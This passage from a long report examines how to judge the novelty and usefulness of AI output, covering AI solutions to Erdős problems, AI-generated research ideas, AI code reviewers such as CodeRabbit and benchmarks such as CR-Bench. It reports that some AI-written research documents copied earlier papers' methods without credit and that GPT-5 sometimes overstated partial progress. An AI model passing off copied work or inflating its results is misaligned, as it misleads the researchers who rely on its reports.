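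A mathematician can check a proof using only the proof and the results it relies on, but confirming that it is new requires ruling out an earlier solution anywhere in the literature, and they can never be completely sure. One of Aletheia's solutions had already appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had answered one of Erdős's questions. Another problem it solved was a variant of one from the 2012 contest that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

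An earlier solution may also use different words. Bubeck and colleagues describe a problem about integrals that a 1984 paper had solved by proving a more general result. That paper mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, so a search for either would have missed it. Another solution was in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

For these reasons Feng and colleagues call their count of new results an upper bound. In notes written ten months later, Liu counts four open problems that Aletheia solved autonomously, instead of five, and does not explain the difference.

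Human mathematicians rarely publish results that are redundant in this way. Feng and colleagues suggest that many of the AI solutions are so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them. They think it highly plausible that people found even the apparently new ones years ago but did not think them important enough to publish. If that is right, absence from the literature is rather weak evidence that a result is valuable, since the result may have been either too hard to find or not worth writing down.

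The origin of an AI solution is also hard to establish. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs for the three rediscovered solutions and saw no sign that it had copied them from the published versions, but it might have absorbed the ideas during training. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces something from its training data without credit. The reader then has to find the source, which is part of the work of checking.

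As Feng and colleagues point out, people who argue that AI speeds up science tend to report cases in which AI did a task faster than a person would have. They often don't subtract the time other people spent on wrong answers, or on searching the literature after a right one.

### What a computer-checked proof does not settle

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean check would have caught many of the 137 flawed answers, but it could not have identified the 50 that missed the question or the eight that were already known. In their survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Jiang, Liang and colleagues point out more generally that a checked proof alone doesn't show that the formal statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new. They want researchers to provide separate evidence of originality and significance, including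 outside review.

Someone has to translate the question into Lean before a computer can check an answer to it, and the translation can be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* sorts the errors by source: the Lean version may say something different from a clear original, the original may leave out a detail that experts take for granted, or the original may contain a mistake, as in Erdős's paper. Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 faulty statements, at least 83% of which were mistranslated.

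AI provers are good at exposing such errors. The maintainers regularly run them on the collection and inspect what they prove, which mostly reveals faulty statements. An unexpectedly easy proof of a famous conjecture is therefore a reason to check how the conjecture was stated. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) follow this rule in *OpenFrontiers*, a set of research problems for testing AI. If a model appears to solve an open problem, they review the statement before claiming anything, because they consider an error there the more likely explanation.

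### When an old result is worth having

The strongest objection to treating known results as useless is that people sometimes ask AI to find them. Bubeck and colleagues had GPT-5 search for solutions to the problems marked open on Bloom's site. It found published solutions to 10 and notable partial progress on 10 more. The references were generally accurate and easy to check. The researchers saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a solution, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

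These 10 solutions were already on the public record, but they were very useful to anyone who might otherwise have worked on the problems. Mehtaab Sawhney, who took part in the search, had spent time on an Erdős problem as a graduate student and recommended it to other students. He eventually found that a 1976 paper, vaguely titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", had solved it. If he had known this at the start, he could have worked on something else. A result that is already known can therefore change a decision if the reader learns that it is known.

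Searches can also lead to new work. One group had just proved a theorem about covering geometric shapes and asked GPT-5 for similar work. The model pointed to a well-known paper from 2000 on balancing several goals at once. The connection was real, although the two seemed unrelated at first, and it prompted the group to extend its theorem.

Even a failed search has some value. Bloom and Terence Tao, among others, began posting reports that AI models had looked for a solution to a problem and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably has no solution. The report isn't conclusive, because a model can fail to mention a source that it names when asked again. GPT-5 Pro had not mentioned Alon's paper to Guruswami and Gopalan, but after they learned of it, the model named it in response to a fresh query describing the same problem.

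This objection is mostly right, and it narrows the claim. An old result is useless to readers who already know it, and it wastes the time of readers who mistake it for a discovery and have to find out that it is already known. If the output labels the result as old and cites the source at the start, the reader can often use it immediately.

### Research ideas that repeat one another or copy earlier work

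Outside mathematics, researchers have tested whether language models can suggest new research projects. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared a language model's ideas with ideas that 49 natural language processing researchers wrote for the study. Seventy-nine researchers, including some of the 49, scored the ideas without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas averaged 4.84.

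To find good ideas, Si and colleagues had a model produce about 4,000 for each topic, then used software to remove those too similar to an earlier one. About 200, or 5%, remained. Most of the ideas were repeats, though each might have looked new by itself. The figure comes from a 2024 model and depends on the similarity threshold the researchers set.

For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled any of 50 AI-generated research documents, rather than to score the documents for novelty. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed significantly from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the earlier papers' authors. The documents didn't credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the copying.

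The two studies are compatible. A reviewer's novelty score partly reflects whether that reviewer has seen the idea before, whereas Gupta and Pruthi's experts searched the public record. Their instructions may have made them quicker to see copying, but the check with the original authors makes it less likely that they imagined it.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. When reviewers scored the finished projects, scores for the AI ideas had fallen from the proposal stage significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, which suggests that a proposal can seem more original than the work it leads to.

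### Ways to score novelty

An expert who searches the literature gives the most trustworthy verdict, but this is slow and hard to repeat. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and judged novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness. Such reviews cover much more than a correctness check, but they are subjective, and every new system needs new ones. Experts also miss things, as the fall from nine new results to five shows.

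Automatic similarity scores take much less work. The usual method turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close two lists are. This works fairly well for removing near-copies from a batch. It is less reliable against the whole literature, where it may miss the same idea written in another field's vocabulary, as in the 1984 paper on integrals. It may also rate two mathematical statements as almost identical because they differ by a single condition, even when one is trivial and the other is a famous open problem.

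An LLM judge can read for meaning and explain its verdict. Si and colleagues tested how well such judges matched experts on the overall quality of research ideas. They first split the human reviewers into two halves, which agreed 56% of the time on which ideas were among the best and which among the worst. Guessing would give 50%. The best LLM judge agreed with the humans 53% of the time. Newer judges may well be better, but the experts' low agreement limits any test of them, as it did with the copy-editors who judged slop. A judge without a good literature search also has no way to check whether it has missed earlier work.

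*Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) introduced α-nDCG, a measure that gives search results less credit for repeating facts from earlier in the list. An evaluator lists the separate facts that a reader might want. A result earns 1 point for each of these facts it contains, but each earlier appearance of the same fact multiplies that point by 1 − α. With α at 0.5, a fact is worth 1 point the first time, 0.5 the second and 0.25 the third. A repeat keeps some value because the earlier result may not actually have contained the fact.

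The measure also gives less credit to items further down the list by dividing the points at position *k* by log₂(*k* + 1). The evaluator adds up the results and divides the total by the highest total that any ordering of the available items could reach.

Suppose a chemist asks for ways to speed up a reaction and gets three answers. Answers A and B suggest the same catalyst, and answer C suggests a different solvent.

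| Position | Divide by | Order A, B, C | Order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.5 ÷ 1.58 = 0.32 | 1 ÷ 1.58 = 0.63 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 | 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 |
| Sum | | 1.82 | 1.88 |
| α-nDCG | | 1.82 ÷ 1.88 = 0.97 | 1.00 |

Without the discount for repeats, both orders would score 1.00. With it, the list that puts the repeated suggestion last scores higher. The difference is small here because the score depends mainly on order, and both lists contain the same three answers. Setting α to 1, so that a repeat adds nothing to the score, lowers the first list's score to 0.92.

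α-nDCG requires someone to decide which answers contain the same fact, which can be hard. After a first look at six AI disproofs of one conjecture, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six contained three distinct arguments, but they called the matter subtle and subjective. α-nDCG also compares items only with one another, so three different suggestions that every chemist already knows would get a perfect score. An evaluator could correct for this by treating facts the reader knows as if they had already appeared in the list, but would then have to find out what the reader knows.

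### Benchmarks built from open problems

A benchmark can avoid some of these difficulties by using questions that nobody has answered. If a problem really is open, a model can't have memorized its solution, and any correct answer is new to the public record.

FrontierMath Erdős tests models on 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on Bloom's site in August 2026. Bloom chose those he thought most interesting and difficult, and included a problem only if a person's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), and four other models resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved five in total.

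Bloom thus judged importance before the test began. This is a sensible way to keep trivial results from counting, though Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that the selection is highly subjective. But the score only shows how often a model solves problems that somebody has already found worthwhile, not how often it would return something trivial or already known if it chose its own questions. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them.

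They also decline to put a number on how novel a solution is. A small, overlooked change to a known method may solve even a famous problem, and experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. The Lean requirement can also add a lot of work. The original proof about unit distances took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI. A model could find a valuable argument and score nothing because it ran out of money while formalizing it.

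The OpenFrontiers benchmark of Yao and colleagues mostly uses problems that people or AI systems solved during 2026. They tested seven models on 40 of these and varied what the models could look up. Without outside sources, each model solved between 0 and 7 problems. With full web access, the best model solved 27. The models produced 181 solutions with full web access, 167 of them in attempts that had fetched a published solution.

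All 181 proofs were correct. A benchmark that reported only the number of accepted proofs would have greatly overstated the models' ability to make discoveries. Models failed to solve one problem in all 28 attempts without access to its published solution. With web access, they solved it in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after opening the problem's page or its discussion thread, which linked to a proof.

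The test without outside sources is a better guide to whether a model can find a result for itself, but using problems solved after the model's training ended isn't a complete safeguard. The published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems in the full benchmark, so Yao and colleagues also report scores that exclude problems solved by related models. With either score, the model is reproducing a result that is already public. The benchmark therefore tests the skill needed for discovery but doesn't show that a mathematician would get anything new.

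### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

Mathematicians may still want more from a result that is correct, new and answers the intended question. On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. The medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding, according to the text quoted in KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026). They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

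One argument is that famous problems used to serve as milestones because whoever solved one had usually found a new method along the way. This worked partly because people were solving the problems. If an AI system can produce a proof that nobody understands, the solution no longer guarantees that mathematicians have gained the method.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but some mathematicians disagree with it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he argues that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before, for instance when they accepted computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. An AI system's output may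 take many people to interpret, and he does not think that is necessarily a defect.

The medalists have a good case against measuring progress by the number of solved problems, but a proof nobody yet understands can still be useful. Someone who needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on a checked proof at once, and other mathematicians can study it later. Bloom has started studying GPT-6 Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture. The model's argument used matrices, and Bloom reworked it in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points, which he found more natural. He regards his account as a placeholder until experts write a full paper.

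## True but minor comments in code review

### A fault of the whole review

In the example of ten comments, each of the eight style remarks wasted the code author's time by itself. Misprioritization is a separate fault, and a review can have it even when the code's author would have welcomed every comment. It depends on the order of the comments, how urgent each one sounds, and how many others surround it, so checking comments one by one won't reveal it. A review is misprioritized if the code's author would get more out of the same true comments in a different order, with different labels, or with some left out.

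Suppose a review makes nine sound suggestions for tidier code, each worth 5 minutes to the author after subtracting the time spent checking it. A tenth comment, about the deleted customer records, is worth 280 minutes. Suppose also that after each comment, 10% of the authors still reading stop.

| Arrangement | Chance that the author reads the serious comment | Expected value in minutes |
|---|---|---|
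| Nine suggestions, then the serious comment | 39% | 139 |
| The serious comment alone | 100% | 280 |
| The serious comment, then nine suggestions | 100% | 308 |

If we use the invented 10% figure, deleting nine welcome comments doubles the value of the review, and moving them to the end is slightly better. If every author reads to the end, the ten comments are worth 325 minutes in any order, and the review isn't misprioritized. The harm from misprioritizing therefore depends on how developers respond to a long list.

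Severity labels such as "nitpick" help only if they vary between comments. If a tool marks all ten comments "critical", the author must rely on their order to judge which matter most.

### How developers answered CodeRabbit

In March 2026, CodeRabbit was the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 of its comments and the developers' replies, from 239 open source repositories between September 2023 and September 2025. They read 297 of the exchanges, worked out categories for the replies, and had GPT-5.1 sort the rest. The model's labels agreed fairly well with theirs (0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the category counts are approximate, especially the smaller ones.

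Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, counting cases where they promised a later fix or opened a ticket. They rejected 56.3% and passed the other 7.3% to colleagues for discussion.

| Developer's response | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11,297 | 36.4% |
| Discussed with colleagues | 2,276 | 7.3% |
| Rejected: no such problem | 7,570 | 24.4% |
| Rejected: deliberate compromise | 4,141 | 13.3% |
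| Rejected: matter of preference | 3,204 | 10.3% |
| Rejected: outside the purpose of the change | 1,763 | 5.7% |
| Rejected: already done or already reported | 822 | 2.6% |

The 58% of rejected comments that Lin and colleagues count as "invalid" include redundant and out-of-scope comments as well as false ones. Only the 7,570 false positives were clearly false. Another 7,345 rejected comments involved deliberate compromises or matters of preference, and Lin and colleagues describe these as technically valid. Adding the out-of-scope and redundant comments brings that number to 9,930. So developers rejected about 24% of all comments because they were false, and between 24% and 32% even though they were probably true.

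The upper figure is probably too high. Some comments in the redundant group suggested improvements the code already contained, which is close to a false claim, and out-of-scope comments can also be wrong. Developers can also dismiss a real bug by calling it intentional. Still, removing every false comment would have eliminated fewer than half of the rejected comments.

In one of the deliberate compromises, CodeRabbit recommended error handling for a new function, and the developer replied that none was intended while the program was a prototype. The comment was correct, but the developer already knew what it said. That makes it redundant by the definition used here, so the 2.6% in the table understates how often CodeRabbit told people what they already knew.

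Preference is the closest category to "true but minor". In another exchange, CodeRabbit suggested shortening a list of test statements with a loop, and the developer replied that the existing version was still readable. But Lin and colleagues labeled each comment separately, so none of the five categories shows whether a comment was too prominent. Their study is therefore only indirect evidence about misprioritized comments, though it is good evidence about unwanted ones.

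They also looked for the causes of the bad comments. For false positives, CodeRabbit had mostly misinterpreted the code under review (43%) or the system's design (another 43%). Only 3% came from missing information about the project's work in progress, such as open tickets and parallel changes. The same gap caused 35% of the redundant comments and 52% of the out-of-scope ones. A tool that interpreted code better would therefore make fewer false comments but might still post duplicates, because much of the information it would need to avoid them isn't in the code.

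### Comments on function and on maintainability

About three-quarters of the comments were about function, meaning defects that could make the program fail when it runs. The rest were about maintainability, such as how the code is organized or documented. Developers rejected the two kinds almost equally often, at 56.2% and 56.7%, but for different reasons. They rejected 35.1% of the functional comments as invalid and 21.1% as valid but at odds with their plans or preferences. For maintainability comments, the figures were 25.1% and 31.6%.

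Maintainability comments were thus more likely than functional ones to be valid but unwanted. But because CodeRabbit made far more functional comments, about two-thirds of the valid comments that developers rejected were about function. A team that switched off all advice on style and structure would still get most of these rejected comments. The whole collection had only 13 comments on naming and visual layout, the usual examples of nitpicking. Either CodeRabbit seldom made such comments or developers seldom thought them worth a reply.

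Over the 25 months, the acceptance rate rose by about 12.5 percentage points, and the share of rejected comments that were valid but unwanted rose by about 7.5 points. Because rejections fell overall, valid but unwanted comments stayed at about 23% of the comments that developers answered, if the overall averages are close to the values at the middle of the period. CodeRabbit's invalid comments became less common.

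### The comments nobody answered

All of these percentages cover only comments that received a reply. Lin and colleagues started with 332,693 CodeRabbit comments and excluded the 91% that nobody had answered. When a comment has no reply, the developer may have fixed the bug without responding or may never have opened the comment. The acceptance rate across all the comments would be about 3% if none of the unanswered ones led to a fix, and 94% if all of them did.

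Evidence from human reviews suggests that comments without a reply are more likely to be useful. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015), a study at Microsoft, found that 88% of comment threads were useful when the code's author didn't reply, compared with 49% when the author did. Authors often made the change without replying, and wrote back when they had to answer a question or explain that the reviewer was mistaken. If developers treated CodeRabbit's comments the same way, the 36.4% figure would be much too low.

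*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open source projects, involving 16 AI reviewers. When an AI reviewer started the conversation, nobody added anything 85% to 87% of the time. On code written by people, a related change followed only 24.5% of the conversations that AI started, so fewer than three in ten of the unanswered ones can have led to a change. The acceptance rate for all of CodeRabbit's comments may well be below 36.4%, although these figures cover other tools and use a stricter test, which also required the change to survive until the code was merged.

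### Other deployments

Trębacz and colleagues avoid the selection problem by counting every comment. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from the company's review tool. That is higher than the CodeRabbit figure, as one might expect of a tool tuned to leave out doubtful and trivial remarks. But the two figures measure different things, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the other 47.3% of comments were false, how many were true but minor, and how many the author put off.

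The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely on its own. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. The comments on AI-written code may have been worse, since the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code, or people may have been less inclined to act on comments about code they hadn't written. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, which seems fair for a gap of seven percentage points.

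More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, although nearly half of the comments led to no changes. Either the people who click a reaction are unusually satisfied, or developers like some comments that they don't act on.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results. Using a collection of 3,109 reviewed pull requests of AI-written code, it compares the 281 that only automated tools had commented on with the 1,176 that only people had. Developers merged 45.2% of the first group and 68.4% of the second. The paper also examines the 98 pull requests in the automated group that developers closed without merging. It counts a comment as "signal" if it contains words associated with crashes, security, design, performance or similar concerns. In 59 of the 98, at most 30% of the comments were signal.

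Chowdhury and colleagues found that noisy reviews were common among abandoned pull requests. Short reviews weren't necessarily good, since many of the reviews with almost no signal had only a few comments. They conclude that noisy feedback substantially contributes to abandonment, but their data don't support that. They never measured the signal in merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. Causation could also run the other way, because a change that no person bothered to review may be one that nobody wanted. Counting keywords is also a crude way to measure importance, since a useful comment may contain none of them.

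In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) describe a small trial in which they asked nine developers what was lacking when a review disappointed them. Four said that it sometimes just explained the code, three that it focused on irrelevant areas, and two that it was factually wrong. The tool used models such as Llama 2, which are weak by current standards, but even so, most of the complaints weren't about factual errors.

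### Human reviewers write useless comments too

Bosu and colleagues provide the best-known human baseline. They interviewed seven Microsoft developers, who rated 145 comments on their own code. The researchers then labeled another 844 comments and used both sets to train a classifier, which they ran on about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. It classified 65.5% as useful, leaving about a third of the comments by professional colleagues as not useful. The useful share varied only from 63% to 69% across the projects.

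The comments that the interviewed developers rated low were mostly false alarms, questions, praise, and remarks about future work. They rated comments on typos, indentation and naming as useful or somewhat useful because, they said, such fixes help with maintenance in the long run. Bosu and colleagues therefore counted nitpicks as useful, so the useless third was not mainly nitpicking. A stricter definition would raise the share of human comments classed as useless.

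Human reviewers write useless comments too, but AI reviewers' suggestions have been less successful on the same measure. Zhong and colleagues found that when comments proposed exact replacement code, developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI. When people started a conversation about human-written code, a related change followed 47.6% of the time, roughly twice the rate for conversations started by AI. The data run only to November 2025, and some of the "human" comments may have been written with AI, so the gap today could be different.

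Part of the difference seems to be knowledge of the project. At Microsoft, 32% to 37% of comments were useful when the reviewer had never reviewed the file before, compared with 65% to 71% when they had. The share kept rising until about the fifth review. In the newer data, human reviewers' most successful suggestions passed on local knowledge, such as a renamed class or a project convention. Developers adopted 76% of these, and AI reviewers rarely made any. An AI reviewer without a record of past decisions is in much the same position as a colleague seeing the file for the first time.

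A comment that is useless to the code's author may still help the colleague who wrote it. Bosu and colleagues note that reviewers can learn how the code works by asking questions, even though authors rated those questions as useless. When an AI reviewer asks a question, the author spends the same time answering, but no colleague learns from the answer unless they read the thread.

### Do minor comments hide serious ones?

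Many developers believe that people learn to ignore a noisy reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues designed their tool on that assumption. In a discussion of AI review for the Linux kernel on the news site LWN, one reader worried about "true positives buried in too much noise". Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, replied that this worry seemed overblown because the tool rarely made firm claims about bugs that weren't there. Both commenters follow the subject closely, but they were giving opinions and offered no measurements of how developers respond.

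The best survey evidence comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Respondents who answered the relevant questions reported how often they encountered various problems with AI review.

| Problem | Share who met it at least half the time |
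|---|---|
| The AI missed important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| The author didn't engage with the AI's comments | 45% |
| Comments were nitpicking | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |

Nitpicking was a somewhat more common complaint than inaccuracy, and nearly half of the respondents said they regularly saw authors ignore AI comments. One interviewee said people were going to ignore a review bot because its first versions had been "super noisy". The survey didn't test this explanation. Authors who fix the code without replying may also appear to have ignored the comment.

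Other answers suggest that most respondents still pay attention to AI comments. When asked about their own responses to AI comments on changes they were reviewing, 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. People may overstate their own diligence, but 78% also thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, which would be odd if they had stopped paying attention to it. About 11% had scaled back AI review because of complaints, or had seen others do so. Noise therefore leads some teams to restrict the tool, but apparently not most.

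There is firmer evidence that people review less carefully when they have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. The study measures the effect of having more changes to review, not more comments to read. The rate at which developers had to undo merged changes stayed stable, so the extra volume did no obvious damage.

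*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers were more likely to address AI comments that were concise and specific. That fits the idea that clutter uses up attention, but the finding concerns a comment's length and clarity, not the number of other comments around it.

The claim that minor comments hide serious ones is plausible and widely believed, but unproven. None of these studies varied the number of minor comments and checked whether developers still fixed the serious bug. The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. A company could take reviews that contain one serious comment, randomly add zero, five or fifteen minor comments, vary the position of the serious one, and record how often the developer fixes the bug.

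### What an acceptance rate can show

The acceptance rate is the share of findings that the recipient acts on. It is easy to collect, comes from real work, and reflects knowledge that an outside judge lacks, such as whether the code is a prototype. Bosu and colleagues found that it tracks what code authors think of the comments, at least when humans write them. Of the comments followed by a code change within one line, 88% were useful, and 78% of all useful comments were followed by such a change.

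But researchers count acceptance in such different ways that their figures can't be put in a single ranking.

| Source | What counts as success | Out of | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The reply accepts the suggestion | Comments with a reply | 36.4% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | All comments | 52.7% | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | A related change survives until the merge | Conversations about human-written code | 24.5% | 47.6% |
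| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code resembles the suggested code | Suggestions of exact code | 16.6% | 56.5% |

Some of these measures miss benefits. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. In 24% of cases, the developer had fixed the code in a different way, so the comment may have helped even though the suggestion counted as a failure. In another 11%, the developer said the problem was fixed, but the researchers found no matching change. Only 29% of the suggestions were incorrect. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* adds that a comment can make a developer think again without leading to an immediate edit.

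Acceptance can also overstate the benefit. One developer told Newman and colleagues that some AI comments sound sensible but make no sense, and that people introduce problems by following them. If code authors hand review comments to a coding agent that carries out every instruction, the acceptance rate approaches 100% and no longer reflects anyone's judgment. Codex already often helped code authors at OpenAI make their changes.

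The most serious weakness of acceptance rate here is that it counts a true but minor comment the same as an important one. Suppose the code's author in the original example fixes the double charge and also all eight style points, since those take only a moment. The acceptance rate is 90%. Without the style comments it would fall to 50%, just as factual precision did. A company that rewarded its reviewer for acceptance alone would encourage comments that are easy to agree with.

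An average over individual comments cannot detect problems with their order or number. To detect these, a team would have to track comments about serious bugs separately and record how often code authors fix those bugs when the comment comes first, when it comes last, and when it appears among a dozen others.

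## Code review benchmarks and what they reward

Benchmarks compare tools more fairly than acceptance rates do, because every tool reviews the same pull requests. But no list of known problems is complete, so a benchmark's makers have to decide how to score a comment that matches nothing on the list. That comment could be false, trivial, or about a serious bug that everyone else missed. The scoring rule determines whether a tool gains or loses by adding true but minor comments.

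### How CR-Bench turns old bugs into a test

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, built a benchmark from bugs that developers had already found and fixed. They started with SWE-Bench, a collection of real problems that users reported on GitHub, each paired with the code that fixed it. They then processed each bug in five steps:

1. Find the earlier change that added the lines the fix later removed. The version-control program Git keeps a record of this.
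2. Find the pull request that contained the change. If the lines came from several pull requests, drop the bug, because no single review could have caught it.
3. Ask a language model whether a more careful review might have prevented the bug, and drop it if not.
4. Have a model rewrite the original report as a short description of the bug, which becomes the ground truth.
5. Have a model tag the bug's root cause, its effect (on security or reliability, for example) and its severity.

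This produced 584 pull requests, each with one known bug. The team checked 174 of them by hand and used those for their tests. About 93% of the bugs in this subset have medium or high severity.

The third step filters loosely because the model's instructions define a preventable bug as any incorrect behavior that an earlier change introduced, which covers nearly every bug. Some of the known bugs may have been almost impossible to spot in review, so a perfect score may not be achievable.

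The AI tool reviews the original pull request without knowing where the bug is. An LLM judge then reads each comment beside the description of the bug and gives it one of three labels. A "bug hit" identifies the known bug. A "valid suggestion" makes a sound point about something else. "Noise" is wrong, irrelevant or insignificant. Only bug hits count toward recall and precision. Pereira and colleagues add two measures that give credit for valid suggestions:

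Usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) ÷ all comments

Signal-to-noise ratio = (bug hits + valid suggestions) ÷ noise

Every comment gets exactly one label, so the ratio equals the usefulness rate divided by one minus the usefulness rate. It therefore adds no information beyond that rate, although it magnifies differences between tools that produce little noise.

Pereira and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in two setups. In the single-shot setup, the model reviewed each code change once. In the Reflexion setup, it then reread the change and its own comments, with instructions to look for missed bugs and keep any comment it was unsure about. The comment counts below are not in the paper but are calculated from its percentages, assuming recall and precision are based on the same hits.

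| | Single-shot | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 27.0% | 32.8% |
| Precision | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Usefulness rate | 83.6% | 66.1% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 5.11 | 1.95 |
| Bug hits | 47 | 57 |
| Valid suggestions | about 1,060 | about 680 |
| Noise | about 220 | about 380 |
| All comments | about 1,320 | about 1,120 |

The single-shot precision was low partly because each pull request had only one known bug. The model made between seven and eight comments on each, so even if it had found every bug, its precision would have been about 13%, assuming one hit per bug. The 96% of comments that didn't match a known bug weren't necessarily wrong.

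Pereira and colleagues conclude that pushing a tool to find more bugs makes it noisier. Noise did rise with Reflexion, but it also wrote about 200 fewer comments in total, and the largest change was the loss of almost 400 valid suggestions. A team that only wanted serious bugs would weigh ten more bugs found against roughly 160 more false or irrelevant comments, while one that also wanted suggestions would clearly prefer the single-shot version. The choice depends on what a valid suggestion is worth, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

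### One labeling rule decides the score

In the running example, an AI reviewer leaves ten comments: a false warning, a correct comment about the double charge, and eight correct remarks about style. The review's signal-to-noise ratio depends on how the style remarks are labeled. It is 9 ÷ 1 = 9 if they count as valid suggestions, but 1 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.11 if they are considered insignificant and count as noise.

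The paper is unclear about whether a valid suggestion must be significant. Its text requires a valid suggestion to be "technically sound and significant" and counts insignificant comments as noise. But the judge's instructions leave out significance. They define a valid suggestion as any valid point that is not about the known bug, with style as the first example, and noise as anything incorrect, irrelevant or not actionable. A judge following these instructions would probably accept a remark about a misspelled word, since it is correct and easy to act on, so the example would score 9.

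Under those instructions, a tool scores lower if it leaves out minor comments. Deleting the eight style remarks would cut the ratio from 9 down to 1. The ratio would stay at 9 if the known bug were instead the one that deleted customer records, which the reviewer missed. The double charge would then count as a valid suggestion and earn the same credit as a comment about a spelling mistake.

This flaw may not have distorted the published results much. Pereira and colleagues told both versions of the reviewer to report actual bugs and leave out style, so most of the valid suggestions were probably about other possible defects. The risk of distortion is greater with a commercial tool that comments on everything, or when a developer tunes a tool to raise its usefulness rate.

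The same team tested more tools in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), published in November. They again reported the usefulness rate, along with the share of known bugs that each tool detected. A team needs both numbers because a tool can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. For example, 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs, while the best systems found about a third.

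The November results also contradict the trade-off reported in March. Rereading raised both the detection rate and the usefulness rate for all four models tested, including GPT-5.2. Finding more bugs therefore does not necessarily produce more noise, and the earlier result may have depended on the prompts or judge used.

Usefulness was also hard to judge. When Pereira and colleagues had three LLM judges label the same comments, GPT-5.4 gave the highest usefulness rate for all nine systems and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the lowest. On 60 comments that three expert developers also labeled, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the developers' majority label 71.7% of the time. The team sensibly advises comparing tools only under the same judge.

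### SWR-Bench and the cost of an unlisted comment

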